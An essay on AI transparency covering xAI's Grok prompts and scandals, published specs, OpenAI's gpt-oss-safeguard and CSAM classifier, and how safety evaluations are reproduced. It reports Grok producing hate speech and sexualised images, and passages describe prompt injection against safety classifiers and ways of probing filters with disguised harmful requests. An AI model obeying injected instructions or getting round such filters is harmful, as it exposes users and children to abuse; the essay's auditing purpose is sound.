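At the end of that week xAI blamed different text, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The company said that an update to code elsewhere in the system had brought back a set of old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and that they stayed in use for 16 hours. It said it had traced the behaviour to three instructions through ablations, experiments in which engineers remove parts of a system to see what changes. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and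 the third was to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to reinforce whatever hate speech was already in a thread.

Willison looked for the first of these lines in the history of xAI's published prompts and did not find it. He noted that xAI updated the public files by hand, and he recommended publishing each prompt automatically as it went into use. If xAI's explanation is right, anyone who audited Grok that week by reading the prompts on GitHub was reading a different prompt from the one in use. Outsiders could not check the explanation, because they could not run that version of Grok with and without each line.

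The mismatch also shows a weakness in the argument that companies will not dare to lie. xAI had promised in May that the public could review every prompt change, but by July Grok was running on instructions that had never appeared in the public files. xAI called this an accident. Penalties for lying do little to prevent accidents, and a company that had deliberately used a secret prompt could offer the same excuse. The comparison with calorie counts is also imperfect, because a laboratory can measure the calories in a biscuit but a customer cannot see the prompt on a company's servers. Proving technically that the published prompt is the one in use requires special hardware.

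### January 2026: permissive wording in plain view

In the next scandal, people could read the disputed wording before the harm occurred. xAI posted new instructions for Grok 4 on GitHub on 6 November 2025. A *Class Action Complaint* (2026) that three plaintiffs from Tennessee filed against xAI in March quotes them. The instructions told Grok to "assume good intent" and to avoid "worst-case assumptions without evidence", and said that words like "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that a person was underage. Another *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which a woman in South Carolina filed in January, quotes a file for Grok 4.1 that gave the model "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" unless other instructions specified otherwise.

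At the end of December, more than seven weeks after the Grok 4 prompt became public, large numbers of X users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs. The March complaint cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

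xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers and then, in mid-January, limited the editing of pictures of real people. DiResta and Szóka (2026), in *Grok, 'Censorship,' & the Collapse of Accountability*, credit foreign regulators and sustained public outrage for whatever xAI conceded. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator had opened a formal investigation. The images were enough to provoke all of this, whether or not anyone had read the prompt.

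Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is suing xAI over sexualised images of her that Grok made. Her lawyers have put the published system prompt at the centre of the claim, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). They quote the lines about good intent and the absence of restrictions, and argue that xAI is responsible for how it designed, trained and instructed Grok. These are allegations, and xAI had not filed a defence when JURIST reported on the case in July. If xAI had kept its prompts secret, the claimants in all three cases would probably have had to obtain the wording through the courts or rely on what users extracted.

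It is unclear how much the wording contributed to the images. Both quoted files contain instructions for chat models. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 list of what xAI had published included no separate prompt for Grok Imagine, the company's image and video generator. The complaints also allege causes outside the prompt, such as xAI's choice of training data and the lack of effective filters on requests and generated images.

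The public files do not settle the dispute about filters, because a system prompt does not show whether xAI's filters existed in December or how well they worked. The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* reports that, in a lawsuit about six months after the scandal, xAI described a moderation system that refuses and escalates tens of thousands of abusive requests. The public safety instructions banned child sexual abuse material, including fictional depictions, but if the estimate of 23,000 images is anywhere near right, the ban did not stop Grok from sexualising children.

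### What other companies publish

xAI was one of only two companies out of eight that published the system prompts of their leading models when the Future of Life Institute compared them in November 2025. The last column of the table comes from a later essay by Alan Chan of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. As Chan noted in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published model specs.

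| Company | System prompts, November 2025 | Published model spec |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published for the Claude website and mobile apps, with a log of changes; tool descriptions and API use not covered | Yes |
| xAI | Published on GitHub for Grok 3, Grok 4, the Grok account on X and the "Grok Explain" feature, plus text added to API requests | No |
| OpenAI | Not published | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Not published | No; Chan is unsure whether rules for an older model, Sparrow, still apply |
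| Meta | Not published | No |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | Not published | No |

The companies behind the three best-known American chatbots still differed in January 2026, when the first complaint described xAI as publishing its system prompts and OpenAI and Google as keeping theirs private. The European Union's code of practice requires companies that sign it to provide their system prompts to regulators, but not to the public.

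Anthropic began publishing its prompts in August 2024, nine months before xAI and without being forced to by a scandal. Willison found one gap in its disclosure in May 2025: the public version leaves out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use, such as web search. These descriptions are also instructions, and a company can use them to influence when a model looks something up and what it does with the results. A change to them would not appear in the published prompt, the same weakness the AI Futures Project noted in the South Africa case.

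The published prompts also do not apply to products that other businesses build on Claude through Anthropic's API. Those businesses write their own system prompts and can keep them secret, so a parent whose child uses a homework app built on Claude would learn little about the app's instructions from Anthropic's website. Chan suggests that such businesses might publish their own specs, which could be more informative than the developer's because they would cover the app's particular use. xAI's files went further than Anthropic's in one respect, because they included the text xAI puts in front of API requests.

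OpenAI publishes a spec describing how its models should behave in general, but outsiders cannot see the day-to-day instructions that might depart from it. xAI's readers could see the instructions when the files were up to date, but had no fuller statement of intent to compare them with. A spec is usually written for people, and the model may never see it while answering a user, while a system prompt is written for the model and contains practical details such as the available tools.

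### From intentions to evidence

A prompt shows what a developer wants from a model, which may differ from what the model does. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, warn regulators against treating prompts as the main evidence of safety. They argue that an instruction's effect depends on its phrasing and formatting, the length of the conversation and the other safeguards in place, and that it varies between models, even those of the same family. They add that models respond to statistical patterns from training and do not interpret a phrase like "be truthful" as a regulator would. People also disagree about what such phrases require. Being truthful might mean citing sources, stating uncertainty or rejecting a false premise in the question.

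A regulator who checks only the wording might pass a company with a good prompt that its model doesn't follow. The company might also write the prompt to satisfy the regulator while shaping the model's behaviour by other means, such as fine-tuning.

xAI's July explanation is good evidence for this objection. Few reviewers would have flagged an instruction to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging, yet xAI identified it as one of the causes of praise for Hitler. The company's engineers found the cause by experiment, not by rereading the prompt. Outsiders can run similar experiments on a published prompt if the company sells access to the same model. They can send a set of questions with a suspicious line included, send them again without it, and compare the answers. Their results will be only as good as their copy of the prompt, and other hidden layers may interfere.

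Outsiders can test a chatbot's outputs without seeing its prompt. NPR tried the request "put her in a bikini" on three chatbots for a story that Michigan Public (2026) carried in July. Google's and OpenAI's refused, and the free version of Grok returned an error when loading images. One request is a tiny test, and all three companies had released image tools in 2025 that would strip people down to bikinis. Still, the two chatbots with secret prompts clearly refused, while xAI's published prompts had not kept Grok from producing millions of sexualised images six months earlier. Whether a company publishes its prompt is poor evidence of whether its product is safe.

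Neumann and colleagues still see value in prompt records. They want companies to document each version, why it was changed and who approved the change, and to include tests showing how reliably the prompt produces the intended behaviour. Companies should repeat the tests after every update and check for needless refusals as well as unsafe answers.

Chan's broader proposal is for developers to publish a spec and then report how far their models follow it. Without such reports, the public might trust a model that ignores its spec, and a company could respond to criticism by rewriting the spec without changing the model. He divides the evidence of compliance into behavioural evidence and process evidence.

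**Behavioural evidence** comes from what a model does. Chan proposes that each system card report a test for every behaviour in the spec, or explain why there is none. Existing cards leave gaps. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, covers the destruction of data but includes no clear test of whether the model pauses to ask for approval when it should. Tests before release can also miss problems that appear only in very long conversations. Chan therefore wants regular results from models in use, and a public collection of reports on serious violations, covering what happened, how the company investigated and what it changed. Outsiders could then use the collection to judge whether an incident was isolated or part of a pattern, which they had to work out for themselves with Grok.

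**Process evidence** concerns how the company makes the model follow the spec, including who is responsible for adherence, whether employees can report serious violations, and what prevents unauthorised changes to the system prompt. Chan points out that xAI's risk management framework of 20 August 2025 describes no measures against such changes. He connects this with the antisemitic posts in July, although xAI attributed those to a faulty code update and it was the May change that it called "unauthorized". The omission is still striking, because xAI had promised in May to add such measures.

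Evidence about a company's review process and evidence from its tests can fail separately. In May 2025 xAI had a review process that would have looked reassuring to an outsider, but someone bypassed it. Good test results apply only to the prompt in use on the day of the test, and xAI's July update changed Grok's behaviour overnight. An outsider would want to know how the model performed and whether the company repeats its tests before each prompt change.

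Chan acknowledges several difficulties. Outsiders may be unable to verify a company's account of its own processes, and a list of the signals the company monitors could help attackers. Scores for how often a model follows its spec may also be hard to interpret. A model that scores 98% is not obviously safer than one that scores 95%, since the companies may have used different tests, and a low score may mean only that the behaviour is hard to instil. Pressure to report good scores could also lead developers to make their specs vaguer or leave out the hardest commitments.

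Published specs offer the least protection against secret loyalties, the danger that most worries the AI Futures Project. A company that had secretly trained its model to serve its chief executive would not put this in the spec, and Chan accepts that a model could follow its published spec and still have such a loyalty. Outsiders would then depend on a whistleblower or an examination of the training data to discover it. Chan suggests that companies describe in their safety frameworks how they intend to audit that data for secret loyalties.

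## Publishing classifiers, content policies and error rates

A system prompt instructs the model that talks to the user, but the filters around that model follow their own rules. A company can publish a filter's written content policy, model weights, threshold and measured error rates.

| Release | What an outsider can learn | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | What the company counts as a violation | Whether the filter applies that definition correctly |
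| Model weights | How the model labels any content the outsider tries | Whether the company runs the same model, and with what policy |
| Threshold | How high a score must be before the system acts | How many harmful and harmless items score above it |
| Error rates | How often the filter was wrong on a particular test | How often it is wrong on other content |

A threshold is hard to use without a written policy or labelled examples. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user of the free moderation filter asked whether a score of 50% for sexual content meant pornography or a woman in a short skirt. Another post included a request for OpenAI to return its cut-off with every score, so that developers could stop guessing. Publishing the cut-off would tell developers when the filter flags something, but they would still need a policy or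 examples to know what kind of content a score refers to.

With a classifier's published weights, outsiders can measure its error rates on their own texts as often as they like. They can also recheck old results after the developer withdraws the model, because they keep the copies they downloaded. Researchers will lose access to Perspective API when Jigsaw closes it.

### A classifier that reads its rules

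OpenAI released the weights of two such models, together called gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. The models read a written content policy, called a policy prompt, each time they run, so a company can change its definition of harmful content without retraining them. Most classifiers learn that definition from labelled examples and have to be retrained when it changes. OpenAI first built this approach for internal use, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*.

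According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a developer puts the policy in the system message and the content to classify in the user message. The model reasons through the policy in one channel and gives its decision in another. The decision can be a 0 or 1, the code of the rule that the content broke, or a label with a short justification. The developer can also set how long the model reasons.

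The guide recommends four parts for a policy prompt: instructions on how to answer, definitions of key terms, criteria separating violations from acceptable content, and examples close to the boundary. Its sample policy on spam allows "This tool changes lives" but rejects "Buy gold rings here!" A site for jewellery traders could reverse the second decision by rewriting one line, without changing the weights, so someone who has only the weights can't tell what a company blocks.

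The policy's wording can also act as a threshold. The sample policy sorts messages by severity, rejects everything rated "likely spam" or higher, and tells the model to choose a lower severity when a case is unclear. Deleting that last instruction would probably make the filter stricter, as lowering a numerical cut-off would.

OpenAI found that policies of 400 to 600 tokens (words or pieces of words) worked best in early tests, although the model can handle about 10,000. Putting several policies in one prompt slightly but meaningfully reduces accuracy. An outsider who tests a published policy alone may therefore get better results than a company that runs it in a prompt with several others.

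### How the public model compares with the internal one

OpenAI keeps the weights of its own filter of this type, Safety Reasoner, secret. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives scores for both and for GPT-5 in thinking mode, a much larger general-purpose model.

| Model | Internal test, all policies correct | 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
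| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |

For the internal test, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference label under every policy. This makes the scores look low. If there were ten policies and mistakes were independent, a model that judged each policy correctly 92.6% of the time would get all ten right 46.3% of the time. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, so readers can't convert the scores into an error rate per policy.

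The other two columns use public datasets. F1 combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) into one number:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

An F1 of 82.9% could come from a precision of 75% and a recall of about 93%, in which case a quarter of the flags would be wrong. It could also come from the reverse, in which case the filter would miss a quarter of the harmful items. A school and a newspaper's comment section might choose differently between those two filters, but the report gives only the combined figure.

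Safety Reasoner scored about six points higher than the larger public model on the internal test and two points higher on ToxicChat, a set of queries to an open-source chatbot. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the two models on the 2022 set. Even the results on the two public datasets would be difficult to reproduce, because the report includes neither the policies nor the prompt used to classify them. OpenAI used its internal policies for the 2022 set and a short prompt adapted from those policies for ToxicChat.

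OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so developers may prefer one for complex risks. It also says the model is slow and expensive enough to be hard to run on all of a platform's content. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its Safety Reasoner examines, and sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that users don't have to wait.

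A test of the reasoning model alone would miss errors made by the small classifiers. If the classifiers sent 95% of harmful items to the reasoning model and it caught 90% of those, the two stages together would catch 85.5%.

Some of the report's other tests reveal weaknesses that OpenAI doesn't list as limits. In one, a user message tried to make the model say "access granted" against the instructions in its system message. The larger safeguard model resisted in 72.8% of cases and the smaller in 51.2%, both worse than the general models from which OpenAI built them. OpenAI considers this less important because users aren't supposed to talk to these models directly. But a filter still reads what users write, and a hostile post could include an instruction to label it harmless. The test didn't measure how often that would work, but outsiders who have the weights can measure it themselves.

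ROOST, an organisation that develops free online-safety tools, worked on the model with OpenAI. Its *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* presents the model's ability to explain its decisions as a main benefit of the release. But the model's written reasoning can contain invented content, according to the technical report, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was supposed to interpret. An auditor should therefore check a decision against the policy itself, even when the explanation sounds convincing.

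### The teen-safety policies

A downloadable filter is of limited use to a developer without a policy to give it. In March 2026 OpenAI published policy prompts for protecting teenagers, described in its *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). They cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals and behaviours, dangerous activities and challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods and services. Common Sense Media, which assesses media and technology for children, and everyone.ai, which works on children and AI, advised on the prompts' scope and on difficult cases.

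These prompts let people argue about particular definitions. A specialist in eating disorders could read the policy on body ideals, collect posts from teenage forums, label them and count the model's mistakes. The developer might need a better classifier if the model misread a clear rule, but rewriting the policy might be enough if the model correctly followed a bad one. OpenAI's announcement gives no accuracy figures for the six policies, so developers who adopt them will have to do this testing themselves.

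A policy for classifying content may also overlook harm that builds up slowly. When a teenager comes to depend on a chatbot, for example, each message could look harmless. everyone.ai has written a separate policy on exclusivity and overreliance that covers such cases.

OpenAI calls its policies a starting point and recommends combining them with other safeguards, such as user controls and monitoring. It also says the policies "do not reflect the full extent of OpenAI's internal policies or safeguards".

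### Are these the filters in ChatGPT?

OpenAI and its partner ROOST have been inconsistent about whether gpt-oss-safeguard, the public model, is the same one OpenAI uses in its products. ROOST announced it as a moderation model "currently used" in important products. The user guide says OpenAI's small classifiers select content for gpt-oss-safeguard, but elsewhere mentions an "internal version" of the model. The technical report says the classifiers select content for Safety Reasoner, and lists that model's scores in a separate row. Most likely, the two models share a method but have different weights.

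Someone who downloads gpt-oss-safeguard and runs it with the teen policies is testing a model related to ChatGPT's filter, with rules that may differ from ChatGPT's. They don't have the internal weights and policies, the small classifiers, or the thresholds that determine what those classifiers pass on. The public models also handle only text, while OpenAI's image generator has filters for images. The comparison with Safety Reasoner dates from October 2025, so OpenAI may have changed the internal model since.

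Suppose ChatGPT shows a 14-year-old instructions for a dangerous stunt. The internal policy might have allowed the instructions, a small classifier might have failed to send them to Safety Reasoner, or Safety Reasoner might have misclassified them. An outsider can't use the two releases to tell which happened.

They do suggest what to test. An auditor who knows that OpenAI runs classifiers that need little compute before one that needs more could send ChatGPT harmful requests without telltale words, to see whether the first stage misses them. The weakness with several policies suggests trying requests that fall under two policies at once. To measure the live system's error rates, though, auditors still have to query it on a large scale, as researchers did with commercial moderation APIs.

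### Error rates for a filter that outsiders cannot test

Querying is much harder when the test material is illegal. Most countries make it a crime to possess child sexual abuse material (CSAM), so an independent researcher can't collect images to test a filter. Companies find known images by hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with a list of fingerprints from confirmed material. New images aren't on the list, so companies use classifiers to find them.

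On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released an image classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) through its API, free to organisations it approves. Alongside it, OpenAI (2026) published the *OpenAI CSAM Image Classifier Model Card*, which describes how it built and tested the classifier, with separate sections on tests with stored images, live traffic, demographic groups and early partners. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) describes the card as the first for any CSAM classifier.

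The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the US reporting hotline, gave OpenAI controlled access to material from past cases to train and test the classifier. OpenAI measured precision and recall on photographs and AI-generated images, and broke the results down by estimated age, race and sex. OpenAI reports weaker performance on images of the youngest children and hasn't yet tested the classifier on video.

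The largest disparity is racial. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Its miss rate for images tagged as Black was therefore about two and a half to four times as high (38.7%, compared with 9.7% to 15.5%). Chance is unlikely to explain the gap unless very few images were tagged as Black. Even with only 100, the margin of error would be about ten points either way, which would still leave the detection rate well below 84.5%.

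The numbers alone don't show what causes the gap. Rodriguez and colleagues note that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, and that classifiers trained on other collections, such as Britain's police database, probably perform differently. They write that if the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children could be more likely to go undetected. They want OpenAI to investigate the causes and show improvement.

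They also praise OpenAI for publishing the result, but one of them, Camille François, is the founding president of ROOST, OpenAI's partner in the launch, which is a reason to discount the praise a little. Their argument about incentives is still plausible. Companies fear criticism and legal liability if they admit that their systems miss abused children, and the first to publish has no competitors' figures to compare with its own. OpenAI now has a documented racial disparity, which a company with a worse classifier can avoid by not publishing a model card. ROOST tries to change this incentive through Coop, its free tool for reviewing flagged content. Coop reserves space for a model card for every outside classifier and displays empty fields if there isn't one.

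Other parts of a model card can be useful even without numbers. An earlier article in Tech Policy Press distinguishes classifiers trained on real abuse images from systems that combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. The combined systems can miss pictures in which the child's face isn't visible, and a safety team that knows which type it has bought can plan for those misses.

### What "90% detection" leaves out

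Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports results from three companies that tested OpenAI's classifier before its release, but the results measure different things. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM, which is the classifier's precision on the highest-scoring images. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that depends on the company's banning rules as well as the classifier. SafetyKit measured recall for one type of image, finding that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

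When abuse is rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct flags, as in the earlier example of rare harmful requests. If one upload in 1,000 is abusive, a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate will correctly flag 90 of every 100,000 uploads and wrongly flag 999. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is about 8%, though a reader could easily take "90%" to mean that nine out of ten flags are correct.

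Keeping recall at 90% and changing the other two numbers gives very different results:

| Share of uploads that are abusive | False positive rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 47% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 91% |

All four classifiers could accurately be labeled "90% detection". To know how many reviewers to hire, a platform also needs the false positive rate at the threshold it will use and an estimate of how common abuse is among its own uploads. A classifier can have high precision on a test set full of abusive images and much lower precision on ordinary traffic, because abusive images make up a smaller share of that traffic. OpenAI's card discusses this difference.

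The 5% row is realistic for some tools. Vera Wilde of the Charité hospital in Berlin reports in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (Internet Policy Review) that research classifiers at a German cybercrime unit have false positive rates of 5% to 7% and sometimes flag pictures of flowers. The classifiers search material that police have already seized from suspects, where missing an abuse image is worse than checking a harmless one. If they scanned the general public's photographs, the same rates would produce more false alarms than reviewers could handle.

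A correct flag can also implicate the wrong person. In 2024 the unit's prosecutors declined to open about 2,300 investigations because hijackers had used innocent people's accounts to post abuse material. Improving the classifier's precision would not have prevented those referrals.

OpenAI also compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new one would flag 48% fewer images while finding about as many abusive ones, so each flag would be about twice as likely to be right (1 / 0.52 ≈ 1.9). This doesn't establish whether reviewers would see mostly genuine cases, since precision could have doubled from 40% to 80% or from 4% to 8%.

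Comparing two classifiers in this way is easier than measuring recall on live uploads. In the example above, the ten images the classifier missed are among the 98,911 it didn't flag, so reviewers would have to look through about 9,900 private pictures to find each one. Companies therefore tend to estimate recall from collections of known cases. Confirmed flags like fal's show that the classifier finds images it has never seen, and images held back from training test the same ability. Wilde therefore goes somewhat too far in arguing that accuracy on new material can't be established in advance even in principle because nobody has the correct labels for it. But neither kind of evidence gives the classifier's recall for a kind of abuse that is missing from past cases.

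### What the card cannot settle

OpenAI's card shows that a company can publish detailed error rates without releasing its weights or test images. Outsiders can use the figures to choose a threshold or demand a correction, but they can't reproduce the 61.3% figure without NCMEC's images and labels and the same version of the classifier. Approved organisations can check the precision of flags on their own platforms. Approval requires a way to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC, so most academics wouldn't qualify.

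Outsiders also can't easily tell which classifier protects ChatGPT. On a page about child exploitation, OpenAI says it checks uploads with hash matching and a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation. The new classifier may have replaced Thorn's or run alongside it. If both run, the recall of either one isn't their combined recall.

The card calls for shared, independent benchmarks, and ROOST has begun research on the accuracy of CSAM detection tools. Past independent tests of hash matching had to use substitute images because researchers couldn't access the real databases. According to Internet Policy Review, the industry's widely quoted figure of one false positive in a trillion has no published method behind it. An organisation that may lawfully hold the images, such as NCMEC, could run several companies' classifiers on the same hidden collection and publish the error rates without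 sharing the images with the companies or the public.

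## Publishing evaluation prompts and code

An outsider can check a company's safety score by rerunning the same test or by writing a new test of the same claim. A rerun can expose arithmetic mistakes, lucky runs and unannounced changes to the system, but it repeats any flaw in the questions or the grading, so it can't show that the test measured the right thing. A new test can expose such flaws, but if the two results disagree, it may be hard to tell which of the many differences between the tests was responsible.

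A dispute about political bias in the summer of 2026 involved both kinds of check. The *Washington Post* put political questions to several chatbots and reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time. The figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was 43%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, followed the newspaper's stated method and got a similar result for GPT-5.5 and 38.0% for Claude.

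The *Post* had told the chatbots to write at most 30 words, at a ninth-grade level. When the author removed the word limit, GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers fell to 62.0%, and without any of the instructions it fell to 34.0%. It fell to 15.8% when the author also dropped questions on which one party's voters barely supported the position the *Post* had assigned to them, such as conquering territory for resources.

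The *Post*'s number was therefore reproducible, but it depended heavily on instructions that few users would give. The lower number is also open to dispute, because dropping questions changes what the test covers and a chatbot can mention both sides while favouring one. When AI models graded GPT-5.5's answers again for any sign of preference, 72.6% leaned left at least slightly. The author released the code and raw data, so critics can restore the dropped questions and recompute the result.

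### What a rerun needs

Rerunning an evaluation exactly requires the test prompts, sampling settings, system version, grader's instructions, scoring code and raw transcripts.

Describing the prompts is a poor substitute for publishing them, because their exact wording can strongly affect the results. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models to write about 14 political topics in 16 languages and measured how close each supposedly neutral passage came to the same model's arguments for and against. Model, language and topic together explained only 12% of the variation. The other 88% was variation among passages by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic, and it came mostly from differences in how the researchers had worded their requests.

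Sampling settings include the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, and the number of answers the tester collects for each prompt. A tester also has to record which system produced the answers, which can be hard. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes outside tests of Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the prompts that the safety filters flagged. The coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, so a tester who read only the answers would have attributed Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

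The scoring code matters because it contains many small decisions. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open guardrail models, which are safety classifiers that developers can download and place around a chatbot. When Young put the same test items into seven prompt templates, the accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. With some templates, more than a tenth of the answers from NVIDIA's classifier were not clearly "safe" or "unsafe", so the scoring code needed a rule for counting them.

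Outsiders with the raw transcripts can recompute a score or grade the answers again without access to the original system. This is valuable for closed systems, which can change without notice, as Perspective API did. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan et al., 2026) released 63,700 raw answers with scripts that recheck every number in the paper. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test of bias in international conflicts, released the prompts, answers, grader's judgements and human labels, along with a digital fingerprint of each file so that anyone can detect later changes. It tested only open-weight models and recorded their exact versions, so others can generate the answers again.

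### When the test's code produces the result

A safety evaluation usually compares a system with a safeguard to one without it. The comparison is fair only if the scaffold, the code that connects the model to its task, is otherwise the same for both. In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, Zhu and Chang (September 2026) found that their own experiment had broken this rule.

Zhu and Chang had AI models play hotel sellers and buyers. The "guardrails" were marketplace rules, not content filters. One stopped sellers from asking about a buyer's budget, and the other stopped them from forcing extras such as breakfast into the basic price. The study measured welfare, which is the value of the purchase to the buyer minus both the seller's costs and what the buyer could have gained elsewhere. At first the rules seemed to work well with all three sizes of model.

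| Model size (parameters) | Original welfare gain | Gain with the same scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | +87.4 | +7.2 |
| 3 billion | +35.0 | −13.9 |
| 14 billion | +28.8 | +23.8 |

In the original version, a seller without guardrails could offer only one package, which the buyer had to accept or reject as a whole. A seller with guardrails offered a basic room and optional extras, and the software picked the best combination for the buyer. Much of the guardrails' apparent benefit came from this more flexible format. When both groups used it, the gain nearly vanished for the smallest model and became a loss for the mid-sized one. The largest model kept most of its gain, but the uncertainty range included zero.

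That remaining gain was also unstable. Zhu and Chang took the four buyers whom the rules had helped most with the largest model, by 229 units on average, and ran each case three more times. The average gain fell to 37.6, even at a low temperature. Some decline was likely, because they had picked the most extreme results. They conclude that the experiment can't show whether guardrails fail. A reader who saw only the first set of results would have had no reason to doubt them, because the unequal formats were in the code.

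### How much of a score comes from the grader

Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's answers are truly harmful. The grader catches 80% of them but also wrongly fails 2% of the good answers. If *p* is the true share of harmful answers, *s* the share of those that the grader catches and *f* the share of good answers that it wrongly fails, the reported rate *r* is:

*r* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f* = 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 3.6%

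The company would report nearly twice the true rate, and more than half of the failures it counted would be good answers. Anyone who knows the grader's two error rates can recover the true figure by rearranging the formula:

*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Outsiders cannot correct the reported rate of harmful answers without knowing the grader's error rates. If the grader caught 80% of harmful answers and never failed a good one, a reported 3.6% would mean a true rate of about 4.5%. If it instead wrongly failed 3.5% of good answers, nearly all the failures would be false alarms and the true rate would be about 0.1%.

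Grader errors also distort comparisons. In the first example, if a company halved its true rate from 2% to 1%, the reported rate would fall only from 3.6% to 2.8%. A perfectly safe chatbot would still have a reported rate of 2%. A company can estimate the error rates by having people label a sample of the same answers, though people disagree too. A grader that works well on one model's style of writing may also do worse on another's.

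### Two tests of political bias

In autumn 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias in which one AI model graded the answers of other models, but the two companies released very different amounts of material.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (9 October 2025) covers 100 topics with five questions on each, ranging from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". GPT-5 in thinking mode scored the answers from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias, such as stating a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. The worst score was 0.138, for the older model o3. OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in their predecessors.

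OpenAI printed ten of the roughly 500 questions and a sentence or two defining each kind of bias. It gave the grader's instructions only in simplified form, with an ellipsis in place of the guidance on each kind. It didn't link to a dataset, code or a collection of answers. An outsider could write a similar test from this description but couldn't rerun OpenAI's, and nobody appears to have published an attempt.

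OpenAI also applied its method to real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That total includes responses unrelated to politics, such as recipes and computer code. If one response in 100 concerned politics, a figure just under 0.01% could mean that almost 1% of political responses showed signs of bias. The estimate also depends on how much bias the grader misses, which OpenAI did not report.

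Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (13 November 2025) uses pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposite sides, such as an argument for the Democrats' healthcare policy and one for the Republicans'. There are 1,350 pairs, one for each combination of 150 topics and nine types of task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each pair of answers helped both sides about equally. The pass rates were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

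Anthropic published all the prompts and the grader's instructions online. Its guide to the release, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, also explains the scoring. The grader chooses between A, B and C, where C means that the two answers are similarly helpful, and a pair passes if the grader gives C a probability above 0.5. A tester who can see only the letter the grader chose has to approximate that probability.

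| Needed for a rerun | Anthropic, November 2025 | OpenAI, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | All 1,350 pairs | Ten of about 500 |
| Sampling settings | Reasoning mode for each model, but no temperature | None |
| System version | Model names, and whether each had a system prompt | Model names |
| Grader instructions | Full | Simplified, with the main guidance left out |
| Scoring code | The grader prompts and a written scoring rule | None |
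| Raw transcripts | None mentioned in the guide | A few examples |
| Published outside rerun | None found of the six-model comparison | None found |

Eleven days after publication, Anthropic corrected the share of Sonnet 4.5's answers that acknowledged opposing views from 28% to 35%, without saying what had gone wrong. With transcripts of the answers and the grader's judgements, readers could have recomputed the figure themselves.

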